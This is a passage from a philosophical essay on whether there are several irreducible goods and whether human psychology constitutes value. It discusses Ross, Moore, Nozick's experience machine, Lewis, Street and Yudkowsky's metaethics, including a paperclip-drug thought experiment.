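The descriptive claim could be true even if the normative claim is false. A man may want revenge for its own sake, but few philosophers would conclude that revenge is good. The normative claim belongs to the theory of the good, which covers what states of affairs are good or evil. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) separates this from the theory of the right, which covers what actions are right or wrong. Someone can therefore accept the normative claim and still believe that the only rule of right action is to bring about as much good as possible, as the English philosophers G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall did.

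Experiments on motives cannot settle the normative claim. Philosophers usually test it by imagining two situations that differ in one respect and judging which is better.

### What "irreducible" means

A good is irreducible if it is good for its own sake, and not merely as a means to, a part of, or a sign of some other good. Medicine is good only as a means to health. A normal blood test is good only as a sign of health, so it has no value if the laboratory mixed up the samples. It is less obvious when something is good only as a part of another good. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian utilitarian, argued that people who love music or virtue for its own sake have made it a part of their happiness. A hedonist who follows him can say that the good in a friendship is the enjoyment it contains.

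The word "merely" matters because a thing can be useful and also good for its own sake. Medical knowledge saves lives and people enjoy knowledge, but neither fact shows that knowledge is good only for saving lives or for the enjoyment it brings.

Philosophers often call irreducible goods "intrinsically" good, meaning that they are worth pursuing as ends. The phrase also has a narrower sense, in which a thing's value depends only on its internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) argued that a thing can be good in the wider sense without being good in the narrower one. A dress that belonged to Princess Diana may be valuable for its own sake because she wore it, although an exact copy would not be. The normative claim needs only the wider sense, which *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered* (Feldblyum) traces back to Greek philosophy.

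"Good" is ambiguous too. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, distinguishes what is good for a person from what makes the world better. The two usually go together, but a stroke of luck may improve a cruel man's life without making the world better. Feldblyum notes that some philosophers are hedonists about what makes a life go well but allow that beauty has a value that does not come from pleasure. They accept several final goods, so an argument can refute the view that pleasure is the only final good without refuting hedonism about well-being.

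### Several goods, and how they compare

The best-known pluralist list comes from W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he concluded that four things are good for their own sake: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, which he called justice. He could find no other goods except combinations of these. He took mutual love, for example, to be a blend of two people's virtuous dispositions towards each other, their knowledge of each other and the pleasure they take in both. A pluralist's list can therefore be much shorter than the thousand shards of desire that Yudkowsky wrote of.

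Ross thought that goods of different kinds can be compared, and ranked virtue highest, then knowledge, with pleasure at the bottom. He thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, describes virtue and pleasure on this view as comparable but not commensurable, meaning that one can always say which is better, but there is no rate at which one can be exchanged for the other. The ranking works like alphabetical order, in which later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. If one could measure both goods, a world with 10 units of virtue and a million units of pain would be better than a world with 9 units of virtue and a million units of pleasure.

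Ross's ranking of virtue above any amount of pleasure is very hard to believe. Skelton objects that preventing a great deal of pain more than makes up for a small loss of virtue. But a pluralist need not accept Ross's ranking. Rashdall also thought that virtue was a higher good than pleasure, but according to Skelton (2011) he held that enough of a lower good can outweigh it. Other pluralists think that some pairs of goods have no correct ranking at all. All these views are consistent with the normative claim, which says only that the goods do not reduce to one another.

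Monism does not guarantee easy comparisons either. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, apparently held that the intrinsic value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature with the mental life of an oyster, which feels a very slight pleasure at every moment and lives for as long as one likes. Suppose the pleasure in an excellent human life averages 100 in intensity and lasts 80 years, for a total of 8,000, while the oyster's pleasure has an intensity of 0.01. On this view, the oyster's life is better than the human one once it lasts more than 800,000 years.

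McTaggart accepted this conclusion, but most people would rather avoid it. Heathwood points out that the case is also a problem for pluralists, because any plausible theory gives some value to harmless sensory pleasure, and enough of it will eventually outweigh everything else on a common scale. One way out is to say that no quantity of the oyster's pleasure equals the best human goods. Mill, on one interpretation, said this about lower and higher pleasures. Monists and pluralists can therefore each accept or reject incommensurable values.

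### Ross's two worlds

Ross's argument that virtue is a final good compares two possible worlds that contain the same amount of pleasure. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. There could be two worlds with the same total pleasure and the same total pain, one where everybody is virtuous and one where everybody is vicious.
2. The world of virtuous people would be better.
3. If pleasure were the only final good and pain the only final bad, the two worlds would be equally good.
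4. So something other than pleasure and pain affects how good a world is.
5. Virtue and vice are the best candidates, since the worlds need not differ in any other important way.
6. Virtue cannot matter here merely as a means to pleasure, a part of it or a sign of it, because the virtuous world contains no more pleasure than the other.

It follows that virtue is good for its own sake, or at least that vice is bad for its own sake, and that this does not reduce to the value of pleasure.

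A hedonist might object that the two worlds are hard to imagine. Kind and honest people help one another, so their world would normally be much happier. To make the two worlds equally happy, we have to give the virtuous people worse luck, such as poor soil and more disease, and we may forget this when we judge which world is better. That is a good reason to be cautious about the judgement, but it does not show that the two worlds are impossible, and Ross's argument requires only that they be possible.

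The hedonist can also say that the worlds are equally good, and many would. They would then need to explain why the virtuous world seems better to so many people. A common explanation is that virtue is so reliably useful that people come to value it apart from its uses. This one case isn't enough to settle whether that explanation undermines the judgement that the virtuous world is better.

A less obvious response is to deny that hedonism makes the worlds equal. The philosopher Fred Feldman has developed theories on which the value of a pleasure can depend on whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. The vicious people presumably enjoy things that nobody should enjoy, such as other people's humiliation, so their pleasures would be worth less. But philosophers dispute whether such theories are still hedonism. If two equally strong pleasures differ in value because one has a worthier object,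 worthiness seems to affect value in the way a pluralist would say a second good does.

Finally, a critic might say that the vicious world is worse only because malicious pleasures are bad, so we can learn nothing about virtue from the case. Ross agreed that pleasures taken in cruelty are bad. But hedonists cannot use this objection, because they hold that all pleasure is good as such.

Ross used the same method to argue that justice is a separate good. He compared two worlds with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the second it is the reverse. If each world has a hundred virtuous and a hundred vicious people, and a happy life counts as +10 and a miserable one as −10, the pleasure and pain sum to zero in both. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to prefer the first world, and neither the amount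 of pleasure nor the amount of virtue can explain why it seems better.

This result is less secure. Ross held in *The Right and the Good* that pleasure is good only other things being equal, and that it may not be good if, for example, it is undeserved. If he is right, the case may show only that undeserved pleasure is worth less, and the allocation of pleasure need not be a separate good. The list of goods would then be one item shorter, though the case would still be a problem for the simplest form of hedonism.

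He also used a comparison to argue for the value of knowledge. He imagined two worlds with the same virtue, pleasure and allocation of pleasure, but with people in one understanding far more about the laws of nature. He thought that world was clearly better. Readers who share his judgement about virtue may be less sure here, since the knowledge makes no difference to anyone's happiness or conduct. The two cases are independent, so someone may accept virtue as a second good without accepting knowledge as a third.

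### The experience machine

Ross's cases concern the value of whole worlds. The best-known case about the value of a life is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine gives its users perfect replicas of real experiences. In the version that matters for hedonism, it gives them a much more enjoyable life than their own. They believe they are falling in love or writing a great novel while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in, and he expected them to refuse. He thought people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person.

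The refusal shows at most what people want, which is not yet an argument against hedonism about well-being. Heathwood describes a better version of the objection, which involves no choice. It compares an ideal life with real friends and real achievements, all thoroughly enjoyed, to a life on the machine that is exactly the same from the inside. If pleasures are experiences, the two lives contain the same pleasures, and hedonism implies that they are equally good for the people who live them. Anyone who thinks the real life is better has to reject hedonism or explain why that judgement is mistaken.

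Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman makes the same point without the technology. The man dies believing that his business is thriving and that his family loves him. In fact his partner has embezzled the company's money, his wife has been unfaithful, and his children despise him. Kagan finds it hard to believe that the man's life went about as well as a life could go. Some people reply that what he didn't know didn't hurt him. They can admit that something was wrong with his life, such as his failure to achieve his aims, but deny that it made him worse off.

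Hedonists have their own example, a woman who has friends, knowledge and artistic success but gets no enjoyment from any of them and is completely unimpressed by them. It seems implausible that they make her life better. This is good evidence that nothing benefits a person who does not respond to it at all, but a pluralist can accept that. Perhaps knowledge benefits her only if she enjoys it, and enjoyed knowledge is still better for her than an equally enjoyed illusion. The example also does not bear on Ross's cases, because, as Heathwood says, the universe isn't the kind of thing that anything could engage.

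Even a firm judgement against the machine refutes only hedonism, and the normative claim requires more. A monist could say that the one final good is enjoyable activity in contact with the real world. But on that view a pleasant life on the machine has no value, though it seems better than a life of constant pain there. If pleasure has some value even on the machine and contact with reality adds more, there are at least two goods.

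### How people answer

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers 2014) found that 84% of respondents to a scenario like Nozick's would not connect to the machine. Professional philosophers answer similarly. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 77% answered or leaned towards "no" when asked whether they would enter the machine, and 13% "yes". About 1,800 philosophers took part, though not all of them answered this question.

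Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the case. He asked American undergraduates to imagine that a stranger at their door tells them they have been living on an experience machine by mistake. They can go back to their real life, or stay and forget the conversation. He told one group nothing about their real life, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

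Weijers then tried to remove the influence of the starting point altogether. In his new scenario, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences on the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life. Respondents were told to ignore his family and friends and say which choice would be best for him.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, brought the choice closer to ordinary life by comparing the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences and one that improves a person's general functioning.

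| Survey | Choice | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers 2020 | Enter the machine | 13% |
| Weijers | Enter the machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| De Brigard | Stay on it, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay on it, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay on it, real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Machine is best for the stranger | 55% |
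| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the functioning pill | 89% |

If people cared only about pleasure or only about reality, it should make no difference whether they start on the machine or off it. But between 13% and 29% would enter the machine, while 46% would stay on it when they knew nothing about the alternative. The obvious explanation is status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has. The Monaco result supports it, since the prospect of a rich artist's life drew no more people out than an unknown life did. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different samples and wordings, but it is still a good reason to think that part of the resistance to the machine has nothing to do with whether the life on it is good.

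But the reversed cases do not show that hedonism is true. About half of De Brigard's students would leave a life designed to be pleasant for one they knew nothing about, a strange choice if only pleasure matters. Attachment to one's present life may also be more than a bias. Someone who stays because she loves her friends on the machine, or the work she has done there, is not aiming only at pleasure. A pluralist would expect the prison result if contact with reality is one good among several and the badness of a terrible life can outweigh it.

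Weijers concluded that his less biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to well-being. That seems right about the surveys. A split of 55 to 45 is far from the near-unanimous refusal that textbooks used to assume, and the agreement among philosophers adds little evidence, since many of them learned the case as a refutation of hedonism. Comparing two lives that feel the same from the inside avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to leave a familiar life, but it still relies on the reader's judgement.

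### Do trade-offs require a single good?

Monists also argue for their view from the fact that people sometimes judge correctly that a gain in one thing is worth a loss in another. For example, a better understanding of physics can be worth an hour of dull study. They claim that such a judgement needs a common measure, and that only one underlying good could provide it. If knowledge and pleasure were good in unrelated ways, asking whether this much knowledge is worth that much pleasure would be like asking whether a line is longer than a sound is loud.

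Pluralists can accept the common measure without accepting that it must be a good, just as the single score for the mother's options was not another thing she wanted. Suppose a unit of knowledge is worth two units of pleasure, so the value of an evening is V = 2K + P, where K is knowledge and P is pleasure. An evening at a lecture with K = 3 and P = 1 is worth 7, and an evening at a party with K = 1 and P = 4 is worth 6. The lecture is better, but the only goods in either evening are knowledge and pleasure.

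The monist can ask why the rate is two to one and not three to one. Most pluralists have no general answer. Ross thought there were no general rules for weighing one duty against another, and that we have to judge each case. A man who has promised to meet a friend for coffee ought to stop at an accident if he can save the victims' lives, but Ross had no formula from which this follows. The political philosopher John Rawls complained that such a view is only "half a conception", because people who weigh the principles differently have no further way to argue.

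This is a real problem, but hedonists share part of it. Bentham needed a rate of exchange between the intensity of a pleasure and its duration, and hedonists also need one between pleasure and pain. The problem is worse if pleasures have no feeling in common. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian and himself a hedonist, reported that he could find no single quality shared by all pleasures, from bodily enjoyment to the subtlest intellectual satisfaction. If pleasures are united by the fact that people like them, the hedonist compares a hot bath with a poem by how much people like each one. That may be a workable measure, but it is not based on a common ingredient in the experiences. The existence of trade-offs is therefore no evidence for monism, though a monist theory may leave fewer rates of exchange unexplained.

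### Simplicity

The other main argument is that a theory with one good is simpler. Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good, and the other things on pluralist lists usually bring pleasure. If pleasure alone can explain why they are all valuable, adding more goods seems unnecessary. Sidgwick thought the philosopher's job was to seek unity of principle, even if this meant correcting common opinion. But rival theories can be equally simple, as they could be for motivation. The theory that only knowledge is good also has one good, and the theory that nothing is good has none.

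Ross and Moore rejected the demand for simplicity. Moore warned against searching for unity "at the expense of truth", and Ross said that loyalty to the facts is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". Both still gave simplicity some weight. Ross, for example, first listed seven basic duties and cut them to five by showing that justice and self-improvement fall under the duty to produce as much good as possible. But he refused to remove a good that reflection supported just to make the list shorter.

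Ross used "the facts" to mean the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people, which he compared to sense perceptions in science. Hedonists will object that these convictions are opinions rather than facts, and that some may be wrong. Ross conceded that some may be illusions, but held that we should give them up only when they conflict with convictions that stand up better to reflection. He also accepted that historical research may show a moral belief to be a relic of old taboos.

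The two sides disagree about how strongly people's agreement with Ross supports pluralism. Suppose someone initially thinks hedonism ten times as probable as pluralism because it is simpler, and then learns that thoughtful people agree with Ross about the two worlds. If their agreement is twice as likely under pluralism as under hedonism, she should still think hedonism five times as probable. If it is a hundred times as likely, she should think pluralism ten times as probable. So simplicity can decide the matter only if people would probably have made Ross's judgements even in a world where pleasure was the only good. Without a convincing explanation of why they would, the normative claim is better supported, and Ross's case for virtue supports it more strongly than the experience machine does.

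### Goodness that does not depend on what anyone wants

The normative claim doesn't require that things are good because people want them. Ross and Moore accepted the claim but denied that wanting a thing makes it good. Moore argued that we can't show that a thing is good just by showing that some person or group desires or approves of it. He also held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal nature, so that, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report, anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree. This rules out desires as the source of value, because two instances of knowledge with the same internal nature must be equally good even if one occurs among people who prize knowledge and the other among people who despise it.

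Moore illustrated the view in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with a beautiful world and a hideous one that nobody will ever see, and he judged it better that the beautiful one should exist. Yudkowsky makes almost the opposite judgement when he says that he would not value beautiful pictures on a screensaver in a closed room. By 1912 Moore had come to think that nothing could be good without some consciousness in it. This restricted which things he counted as good, but he still did not think that they are good because somebody wants them.

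In "The Nature of Goodness", a chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross divided theories of value into those that treat goodness as a quality of the good thing and those that treat it as a relation between the thing and something else. He argued that the relational theories in effect deny that anything is intrinsically good. He was arguing partly against the American philosopher R. B. Perry, who held that a thing has value whenever someone takes an interest in it. Ross held that virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure are all good because of what they are.

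Three of the goods on Ross's list are states of mind, and the fourth, justice, is a relation between states of mind. None of them could exist without minds, so he could agree that we learn from psychology where the good things are. But on his view, whether someone's kindness is good does not depend on whether she or anyone else wants people to be kind.

Ross later modified the theory without giving this up. In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he wrote that virtue and intellectual activity are good in themselves, but that justice and other people's pleasure are good because it is right to take satisfaction in them. Even this version refers to the satisfaction people ought to take, so other people's happiness would still have value if a cruel population took no satisfaction in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he returned to his earlier position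 in his last book on ethics.

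## The metaethical claim: human psychology makes things valuable

The metaethical claim is that things are valuable because of facts about human psychology. It contradicts Ross and Moore, who believed that kindness would be good whatever anyone wanted. Its defenders often start from the observation that judgements of value occur in human minds, which have a natural history. Ross and Moore could accept this, and it supports the claim less than it seems to, because psychology can relate to value in different ways.

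### Causing, detecting and constituting value

Human psychology may *cause* people's beliefs about value. Parents believe that their children's lives matter partly because natural selection favoured parents who loved their children. But the cause of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Most people believe that 7 × 8 = 56 because a teacher made them memorise it, but it would be true whatever they had been taught.

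Psychology may also help people *detect* value. Svavarsdóttir's *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (2020) describes what she takes to be the standard method of identifying things that are good for their own sake. One gets clear on what a thing is like and sees whether one responds to it, emotionally and in one's motives, as someone who valued it would. For example, a woman judging a piece of music listens closely and notices whether it moves her. The music may have been good before she heard it, so her response need not be what makes it good.

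The metaethical claim is that human psychology *constitutes* value, meaning that being valuable consists in some fact about minds. Money is similar. A banknote has purchasing power because people are disposed to accept it, and it would have none if everyone permanently refused it. On the metaethical claim, kindness, knowledge and pleasure are valuable in roughly the same way.

Suppose everyone takes a drug that removes all their desires except the desire for more paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal in writing on AI. If psychology only causes beliefs about value, the drug changes what people believe and leaves paperclips as worthless as before. If psychology detects value, the drug has damaged people's ability to detect it. The drug could make paperclips valuable only if psychology constitutes value, and even then it depends on which facts about minds constitute it.

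In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the post that sets out his metaethics, Yudkowsky writes that evolutionary psychology leaves no reasonable doubt about where morality came from. Ross could agree with him about the origin of moral beliefs and still deny that their origin makes them true. The philosopher Sharon Street has tried to answer this kind of objection by arguing that natural selection could have matched our judgements to independent facts about value only by coincidence.

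### Simple subjectivism

The simplest version of the metaethical claim is that a thing is good if and only if people, as they are, want it for its own sake. On this view, if everyone took a drug that made them want only paperclips, paperclips would be good, and a child's life would be good only if the child would help to make them. Even without a drug, if everyone alive wanted animal suffering for its own sake, it would be good.

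Another form of the view makes what each person should do depend on that person's own desires. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith discusses an example of Philippa Foot's that counts against it. If we tell a man that he should catch the noon train because he wants to go home, we withdraw the advice if he stops wanting to go home. But if a man has been cruel, we still think he shouldn't have been, even when he tells us truthfully that kindness would have served none of his desires. This counts against the idea that ordinary moral judgements are about the wants of the person judged. It doesn't prove that morality has some special authority over people who reject it, because, as Foot pointed out, etiquette is similar. Someone who answers a formal third-person letter in the first person has broken a rule, whether or not he cares about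 it.

### Reflective equilibrium

A more careful subjectivist bases value on the attitudes people would have if they thought harder or knew more. The best-known description of thinking harder is reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He adapted the idea from Nelson Goodman, who had argued that we justify rules of inference by checking them against the particular inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by checking them against the rules.

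Suppose a woman believes that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness. She also believes that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. If the killing would produce more happiness, she can't keep both beliefs, so she revises the one she is less sure of. She might limit the principle to actions that violate nobody's rights. The new principle may clash with another of her beliefs, such as that a general may sometimes sacrifice a few soldiers to save a city, and she has to adjust again. She reaches equilibrium when her principles account for her particular judgements and she no longer wants to change either. In what Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, she has also considered the rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

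Reflective equilibrium can be either a way of detecting value or part of what constitutes it. Ross used nearly the same procedure, giving up moral convictions only when they conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection, but he thought that its result could be false. A subjectivist may instead hold that a judgement is true because it would survive the procedure. The difference matters if two people start with different convictions and reach different equilibria, which the procedure allows. On Ross's view at least one of them must be wrong, whereas a subjectivist may have to say that both are right.

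Requiring coherence does not solve the problem of the drug if people begin to reflect after taking it. Someone who wants only paperclips has one principle, and all her particular judgements agree with it, so she is already in reflective equilibrium.

### Lewis's theory

The philosopher David Lewis proposed an influential version of the claim at a 1989 symposium. His paper *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted as Lewis, 1999) defines values as exactly those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't crave it does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when people imagine the thing as fully and vividly as they can. Everybody might therefore be wrong about a value, for example because nobody had properly imagined living with it. According to *What Would Lewis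 Do?* (Nolan, 2021), Lewis called the position "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

The theory is attractive partly because it requires only people and their dispositions, which everyone already believes in. It might also solve what Smith calls the moral problem. Judgements about what is right seem to be beliefs, but people who make them also seem to acquire a motive to act on them, unless something like depression or despair interferes. Motives require desires, and believing something is different from wanting to do anything about it, so it is puzzling how a belief could bring a desire with it. This is easier to explain if the belief is itself about desires. In a variant by Smith (2009), a person who judges something desirable believes that she would want it if she were fully rational. If she believes this and still doesn't want it, she fails by a standard she accepts.

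Lewis wrote that, when we investigate values, we ignore any alleged possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value. He thought his theory explained this, since it rules that possibility out. Svavarsdóttir doubts that people do ignore it. Someone may care a great deal about keeping her surroundings spotlessly clean and still doubt that this is of great value. Lewis could answer that she doesn't really value cleanliness, or that the example lacks a detailed story in which a particular thing is a value although we are not disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir replies that theology can supply the detail. A believer might hold that God made humility good and that human beings are too proud ever to value it, even under ideal conditions. The believer may be wrong, but he doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "value". Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not defended his theory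 as an account of the ordinary concept, though it might do as a proposal to reform it. That is a serious problem for Lewis, who meant his theory as a definition, but a smaller one for the metaethical claim, because people may be mistaken about what value consists in, as they once were about water.

The implications of Lewis's theory for the drug depend on whom "we" refers to. If it refers to whoever is alive at the time, and the drugged people also want to go on wanting paperclips, they will value paperclips however vividly they imagine them, so paperclips will be values. One might object that drugged people aren't in ideal conditions, but the drug need not cloud their thinking or imagination. Excluding them only because the drug gives them bad values would make the theory circular, because it defines good and bad values by what people would value in ideal conditions.

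If "we" refers to people as they actually are, paperclips remain worthless after the drug. Lewis claimed that his theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but admitted that "it comes too close for comfort".

### Street's constructivism

Street is more willing than Lewis to accept that values could have been different. Her constructivism, which she has developed in papers since 2008, starts with someone who already values some things. A judgement that something is valuable is true for that person if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements of value. Suppose a mother values smoking only because it calms her, and she cares more about living to see her children grow up. If she thinks she has good reason to keep smoking, she is mistaken by her own standards. On this view, something like reflective equilibrium makes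 things valuable, and there is no further fact about value for her reflection to discover.

Constructivists who follow Immanuel Kant hope to show that anyone who values anything must, on reflection, also value other people. Street denies this and thinks that what follows from a person's standpoint depends on what the person happens to value. Philosophers test such views on an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people and whose values are perfectly coherent. On Street's view, he has reason to torture them, and everyone else has excellent reason to stop him.

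Street takes a similar view of the drug. It leaves a woman with nothing to weigh against paperclips, so if she judges them worth pursuing, they are good for her, and other things are good for her only as means to them. (If the drug left her with a craving but no such judgement, Street could say that she no longer values anything.) For a woman who has not taken the drug, it is a catastrophe, and she has strong reason to keep it out of the water supply. Street thinks neither woman is right independently of anyone's standpoint. Her view is broader than the metaethical claim, because she thinks anything that values things can make them valuable for itself, whether or not it is human.

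### Yudkowsky's fixed computation

Yudkowsky wants to say both that paperclips would be worthless even if everyone had taken the drug and that the standard by which they are worthless exists only in human minds. He does this in *The Meaning of Right* by distinguishing two kinds of function, using the word "sexy" as his example. As a two-place function, "sexy" takes an admirer and an object of admiration, and the answer depends on both. As a one-place function, it takes only the object, because one particular admirer's taste is built in.

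Yudkowsky holds that "right" is a one-place function. It evaluates a situation by whether a child lived, whether anyone else died, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, whether justice has been done, and many other things, without reference to anybody's current desires. Nobody could write the whole function down, because it is too large and people use it without knowing what is in it. It also includes the arguments that would change Yudkowsky's mind if he heard them, so he can treat his present values as approximating those he would hold after hearing every argument, as far as that extrapolation is coherent. This resembles wide reflective equilibrium with an unlimited supply of arguments.

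He compares rightness to remainders, imagining people whose brains automatically noticed the remainder when they divided any group of objects by five, so that 17 pebbles looked like 2 pebbles in that respect. They would be wrong to think the remainder was a physical property of the pebbles, like an electric charge. But they would be right that 17 leaves a remainder of 2, and a drug that made everyone see 3 would not change the arithmetic.

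Yudkowsky's own example is a pill that makes him want to kill people. If he took it he might kill someone, but it would not be right, because the function called "right" would give the same answer as before. By the same reasoning, the paperclip drug would not make paperclips more valuable. He contrasts this with choosing ice cream. If a man who prefers walnuts to almonds came to prefer almonds, it would be right for him to order a different flavour, because his preference is part of the reason for the choice, whereas wanting to save a child is not part of the reason for saving one.

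### What fixing the reference changes

Saul Kripke illustrates how a word's reference can be fixed with "metre", which scientists once defined as the length of a particular metal bar in Paris. If someone had heated the bar, it would have grown longer than a metre. The bar determined which length the word refers to, but that length does not vary with the bar. In Yudkowsky's theory, human minds play the role of the bar.

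A village of 100 happy people who own 1,000 paperclips illustrates the effect. For simplicity, suppose the ordinary human standard counts only happy lives. The villagers all take the drug, work day and night in a factory, and end up with a million paperclips and no happiness.

| | Before the drug | After the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary human standard** | 100 happy lives | 0 happy lives |
| **Drugged standard** | 1,000 paperclips | 1,000,000 paperclips |

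A simple subjectivist judges the village by the upper standard before the drug and by the lower one afterwards. She must say it holds a million good things at the end, but she can't say whether that is better than 100 happy lives, because the two standards have no common unit. Yudkowsky applies the upper standard both times and finds a disaster. Lewis does the same if "we" means people as they actually are. A drugged villager who fixes "right" to her own attitudes applies the lower standard both times and finds a thousandfold improvement. Street can describe either comparison, as long as she says whose standpoint it is from.

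Fixing the reference therefore gives the verdict that most people would give, but it also weakens the metaethical claim. A door that is two metres high doesn't get its height from the metre bar in Paris. Similarly, if "right" names a fixed function, saving the child is right because the child lives. Psychology explains only why people use the word for that function rather than another. Yudkowsky and Ross then agree that kindness would still be good in a world where nobody valued it, although they disagree about what goodness is. On this reading, Yudkowsky believes that human attitudes determine what "valuable" means, not that they give things value in the way that acceptance gives banknotes their purchasing power.

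### Whether the fixing is arbitrary

The drugged villagers can fix the reference of "right" too. When they say that making paperclips is right, they speak truly in their own language, and they can add that it would remain right if an antidote made them want children again. Lewis saw this problem in his own theory. He wrote that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze while using the word "value" just as we do now. "Our actual dispositions" would then have referred to those dispositions, and we would have spoken truly if we had said that seasickness was a value. He thought that fixing the reference makes this worry harder to express but does not remove it.

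Nobody minds that the metre is arbitrary, because anyone can convert metres into feet and nothing important depends on the choice. People do mind the idea that value is arbitrary in the same way. Most of us think the villagers are wrong, and it is disappointing to learn that they only mean something else by "right".

Yudkowsky answers that no one can choose a standard from a neutral position. He asks his readers to imagine a great light in the sky telling them that happiness is bad and that they should kill babies. They would still have to use the values they already have to decide whether to obey. Similarly, people who wonder whether their brains are reliable have only their brains to check with.

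He adds that this view does not require anyone to trust every instinct. A man who feels disgust at interracial marriage can weigh the disgust against his other values, including the thought that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody, and conclude that the disgust is worthless. People who once thought it right to enslave defeated enemies could have been wrong by their own standard, if the right arguments would have changed their minds.

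This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a standard that presupposes nothing, but it is not an argument for the metaethical claim. Ross also had to use his own mind to find out what is good, just as a physicist has to use hers to find out the mass of the electron, which does not depend on her. Whether our attitudes constitute value or detect it, we should expect to have to judge by them. If Ross is right, however, he has to explain how anyone detects value, and the subjectivist does not.

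A related complaint is that facts about our dispositions seem irrelevant. A woman who is told that she is disposed to value loyalty may reasonably ask "So what?" Svavarsdóttir suggests that a subjectivist could reply that people may ask whether something is valuable in order to do the thinking and feeling themselves, rather than to learn a fact about their dispositions. An oracle that answered at once would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer to a reader on the first page of a thriller. This describes private reflection quite well, but it is less convincing about urgent decisions, where most people would be very glad of the oracle.

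### Whether "human" names one psychology

Fixing "right" to human attitudes requires a set of attitudes that human beings share, including how much weight they give each good. In the earlier example of an evening out, a unit of knowledge was worth two units of pleasure, and the lecture beat the party by 7 to 6. For someone who counts a unit of each equally, the party wins by 5 to 4. Two people could agree completely about which things are good, hear every argument, and still disagree about where to spend the evening.

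If each speaker's word "right" refers to that speaker's own function, then two people who still disagree about whether eating meat is wrong after hearing every argument aren't contradicting each other, though they think they are. In the same way, "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" don't contradict each other when different people say them, because "I" refers to a different person each time. The alternative is to require that everyone share an attitude toward a thing before it counts as valuable. One determined dissenter could then prevent it from being valuable, and there might be no values at all.

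Lewis's answer was to let the claim vary in strength. A person who calls something a value may mean that all mankind are disposed to value it, or failing that nearly everyone alive today, or the people in the conversation, or at least himself. He makes all these claims at once and waits to see which he can defend. This seems true to how people argue, since they start by speaking for everyone and retreat to weaker claims when they must. But it also means that if the two sides turn out to be disposed to value different things, their dispute may end without either having been wrong about value.

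Yudkowsky relies on the similarity of human minds. In *The Meaning of Right*, three people find a pie, and the idea of giving each of them a third is bound to occur to all three. He thinks many disagreements that look final would shrink if both sides knew all the facts and had a million years to think. If one of the three is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, Yudkowsky says fairness is an equal division, not "what everyone thinks is fair". But the psychopath is human, so the standard that makes his demand unfair is shared by people relevantly like Yudkowsky, not by all humans.

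There is no direct evidence of what people would value after a million years of reflection, and Yudkowsky's confidence about it is mostly a guess based on biology. Still, the objection is only a limited problem for subjectivism. By nearly every human standard, however it weighs one value against another, the village was better before the drug than after it. The word "bald" has no exact meaning either, but it clearly applies to a man with no hair. A subjectivist can accept that "good" is equally imprecise and that close questions may therefore have no single answer.

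### Aliens, and Hanson's doubt

Intelligent octopuses on another planet might feel pain, love their young and care most about arranging stones in patterns that mean nothing to us. It would be wrong to torture them for fun, but a theory that ties value to human psychology may seem to leave them out.

A human standard can apply to creatures who aren't human, because most people care about others' suffering whatever the sufferer's species. If actual human psychology fixes what "good" and "bad" refer to, an octopus's pain would be bad even if humans had never existed. Many people also think it good that others get what they care about, within limits, so an alien's stone patterns may have some value too. Those limits would exclude an alien's wish to cause pain.

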